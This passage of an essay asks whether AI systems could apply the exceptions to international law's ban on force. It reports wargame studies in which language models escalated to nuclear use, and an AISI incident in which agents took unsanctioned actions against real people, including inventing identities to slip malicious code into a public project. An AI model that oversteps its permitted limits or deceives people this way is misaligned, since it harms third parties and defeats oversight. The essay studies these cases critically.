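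|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence against an attack under way | An armed attack is happening, and force is necessary and proportionate | The state under attack | The Security Council, and sometimes a court | An immediate report, and an end to force once the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace | Partly. It could detect a missile, but proportionality is harder to judge |
| Self-defence against an imminent attack (disputed) | The other state is about to attack, and nothing else will stop it | The threatened state | The same | The same | Doubtful. It would have to infer another government's intentions |
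| Force against an armed group abroad (disputed) | The group has carried out an armed attack, and the host won't or can't stop it | The victim state | The Council, which often discusses nothing | An immediate report | Partly. It could gather evidence, but officials must normally approach the host |
| Security Council authorisation | What the resolution permits, where and until when | The Council | The Council | Any reports the resolution requires | Partly. It could check dates and places, but vague phrases have caused wars |
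| Humanitarian intervention without the Council (rejected by most states) | Mass killing is under way, and force would save lives | The intervening states | No dependable reviewer | No agreed duty | No. There is no accepted right, and the effects of force are too uncertain |
| Rescue of nationals (disputed) | Nationals are in imminent danger, and the host has failed them | The nationals' state | The Council and other states | Immediate withdrawal, and perhaps compensation | Partly. It could locate people, but not settle who counts as a national |
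| Necessity, without force | A grave and imminent peril, no other way, and no serious harm to the other state's essential interests | The state, but not as sole judge | A court, if one has jurisdiction | A return to compliance, and perhaps compensation | Yes, in narrow cases that officials have prepared for, such as the attack on hospitals |

An AI system could most easily meet the conditions that concern present, measurable facts. It would have more trouble judging what another government intends, or what would happen if nobody acted. Governments have made their worst mistakes on these questions, so an AI system could improve on their record without being perfect. But better predictions would help the state that holds the exception decide well, and wouldn't transfer the exception to the system.

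### Many copies, one reading

Governments read the exceptions differently, which limits the damage from any one reading, but copies of the same AI model might all read an exception the same way. Suppose ten governments each have a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless event for an imminent attack. If their errors are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will make the mistake, but almost no chance that all ten will. If all ten rely on identical copies of one model, the chance that any of them makes the mistake falls to 10%, but if one does, all ten do. The average number of mistakes is one in both cases, but ten simultaneous attacks would be much harder to contain than one.

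This is an inference from how developers distribute models, not an observed event. Copies would not always agree, because models give different answers to slightly different prompts. A developer could also correct the reading in every copy at once, which nobody can do with ten foreign ministries.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that lawmakers didn't design existing laws for the small decisions of billions of AI agents, and that something harmless when a person does it may be harmful when AI systems do it very fast or in large numbers. One agent that briefly probes a foreign hospital's website causes no trouble, but a million doing so at once could shut the site down.

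Shared models could also distort the evidence for customary law. If thirty governments took legal advice from the same model and then claimed the same new exception, their claims would look like broad agreement among states even though they came from one source.

### Are states enough like persons?

Critch treats skin and borders alike, and so relies on a comparison between persons and states. The American philosopher Michael Walzer examined this comparison in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), where he called it the "domestic analogy". It treats an invasion like an armed robbery or a murder. Walzer thought that a state's rights come from those of its members, whose shared way of life it protects, and not from the state literally being a person. Foreigners usually know too little about that life to judge it, so they should presume that a government fits its people unless it massacres or enslaves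 them.

Charles Beitz, an American political theorist, rejected the analogy between states and persons in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He argued that a state can't have the autonomy a person has because it has no single consciousness or will. Its claim to be left alone depends on how just its institutions are. An unjust government has a weak claim, although there may be practical reasons not to intervene, such as the likelihood of making things worse.

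Beitz seems right that a border matters because of the people behind it. But his view is difficult to build into an AI system, which would have to judge the justice of each country's institutions before deciding how far to respect its border. Critch wanted boundaries to avoid this kind of disputed judgement. Under Walzer's approach, the system could respect every border by default and recognise exceptions only for extreme abuses that outsiders can see. Even then, the analogy fails in one important way, because a patient consents to surgery on her own body, while a government that invites foreign troops consents for millions of people, some of whom it may be persecuting.

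Another weakness of Critch's measure of infiltration as a model of the law is that it counts influences the law permits. If a drama streamed from abroad changes what voters want, news about foreign television may help even an observer who has read every official report predict the country's next decisions. The measure would then be above zero, though no general rule forbids exporting a drama. Trade and tourism can have the same effect, and the law permits most of what enters a country. A system that tried to minimise infiltration would avoid harmless exchanges, but it could still bully a government because the measure misses threats.

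AI systems also lack a reason for restraint that states have. A government that attacks its neighbour risks retaliation and sets a precedent that others may use against it. An AI system has no territory to lose and can't be a party to a treaty. It has no right of self-defence either, so it can't claim a right to copy itself onto a foreign server if officials decide to switch it off. A state that deploys an agent has its own border to protect, which is another reason to require a state's authority. A company has weaker reasons for restraint, mostly fines, lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

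### How models have behaved

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five language models ran imaginary states through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. All were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes including nuclear weapons, and none calmed the crisis over the course of a game. The paper reports that, in a modified version of the game, two simple, non-technical measures greatly reduced escalation, so the behaviour depends partly on how people set up and instruct the models.

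It also describes a benchmark with questions about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models were most aggressive when they played the United States, but a rule about borders shouldn't depend on which country the system represents.

Kenneth Payne, a British scholar of strategy, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three models led opposing nuclear powers in 21 games, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also reports his findings that threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to yield, and that models under pressure reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew. It cites other research in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often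 when told to reason in Japanese rather than English.

These experiments are weak evidence about legal judgement, because a state under attack may escalate lawfully, a model may treat a game as fiction, and the older models are out of date. But the models' sensitivity to language and national identity matters for any exception, since the same facts should lead to the same answer.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence of AI behaviour outside a simulation. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge in July 2026, using seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see what the models could do. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single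 run. If each run used one model, unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%).

In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left instructions online that later agents found and used.

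The agents were trying to finish a task, not to prevent a disaster, so they weren't misreading an exception. OpenAI explains that the prompt listed the networks they could attack and some systems that were off limits, but didn't cover how they could use the open internet. The agents acted as though anything not forbidden was allowed, whereas international law forbids force unless an exception allows it. AISI also warns that the conditions were unusually permissive, that faulty prompts made some runs look impossible to solve by permitted means, and that it can't be sure the agents knew the people were real. But some agents behaved this way even when they had all the instructions they needed.

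Developers' documents favour restraint. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, bars Claude from taking high-stakes actions that the people it works for have forbidden or would forbid if asked. Claude may object or decline to take part. The constitution's absolute prohibitions limit Claude's own actions and don't set goals for it to pursue. For example, Claude must never help anyone make a biological weapon, but the prohibition doesn't require it to stop others from making one. These prohibitions therefore rule out committing one violation to prevent ten, a question Lakin left open.

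Written instructions don't guarantee behaviour, as the tests of Mythos 5 show. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful unauthorised actions, such as gaining excessive access or getting round controls. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and no developer would have been able to test its system in a real emergency abroad.
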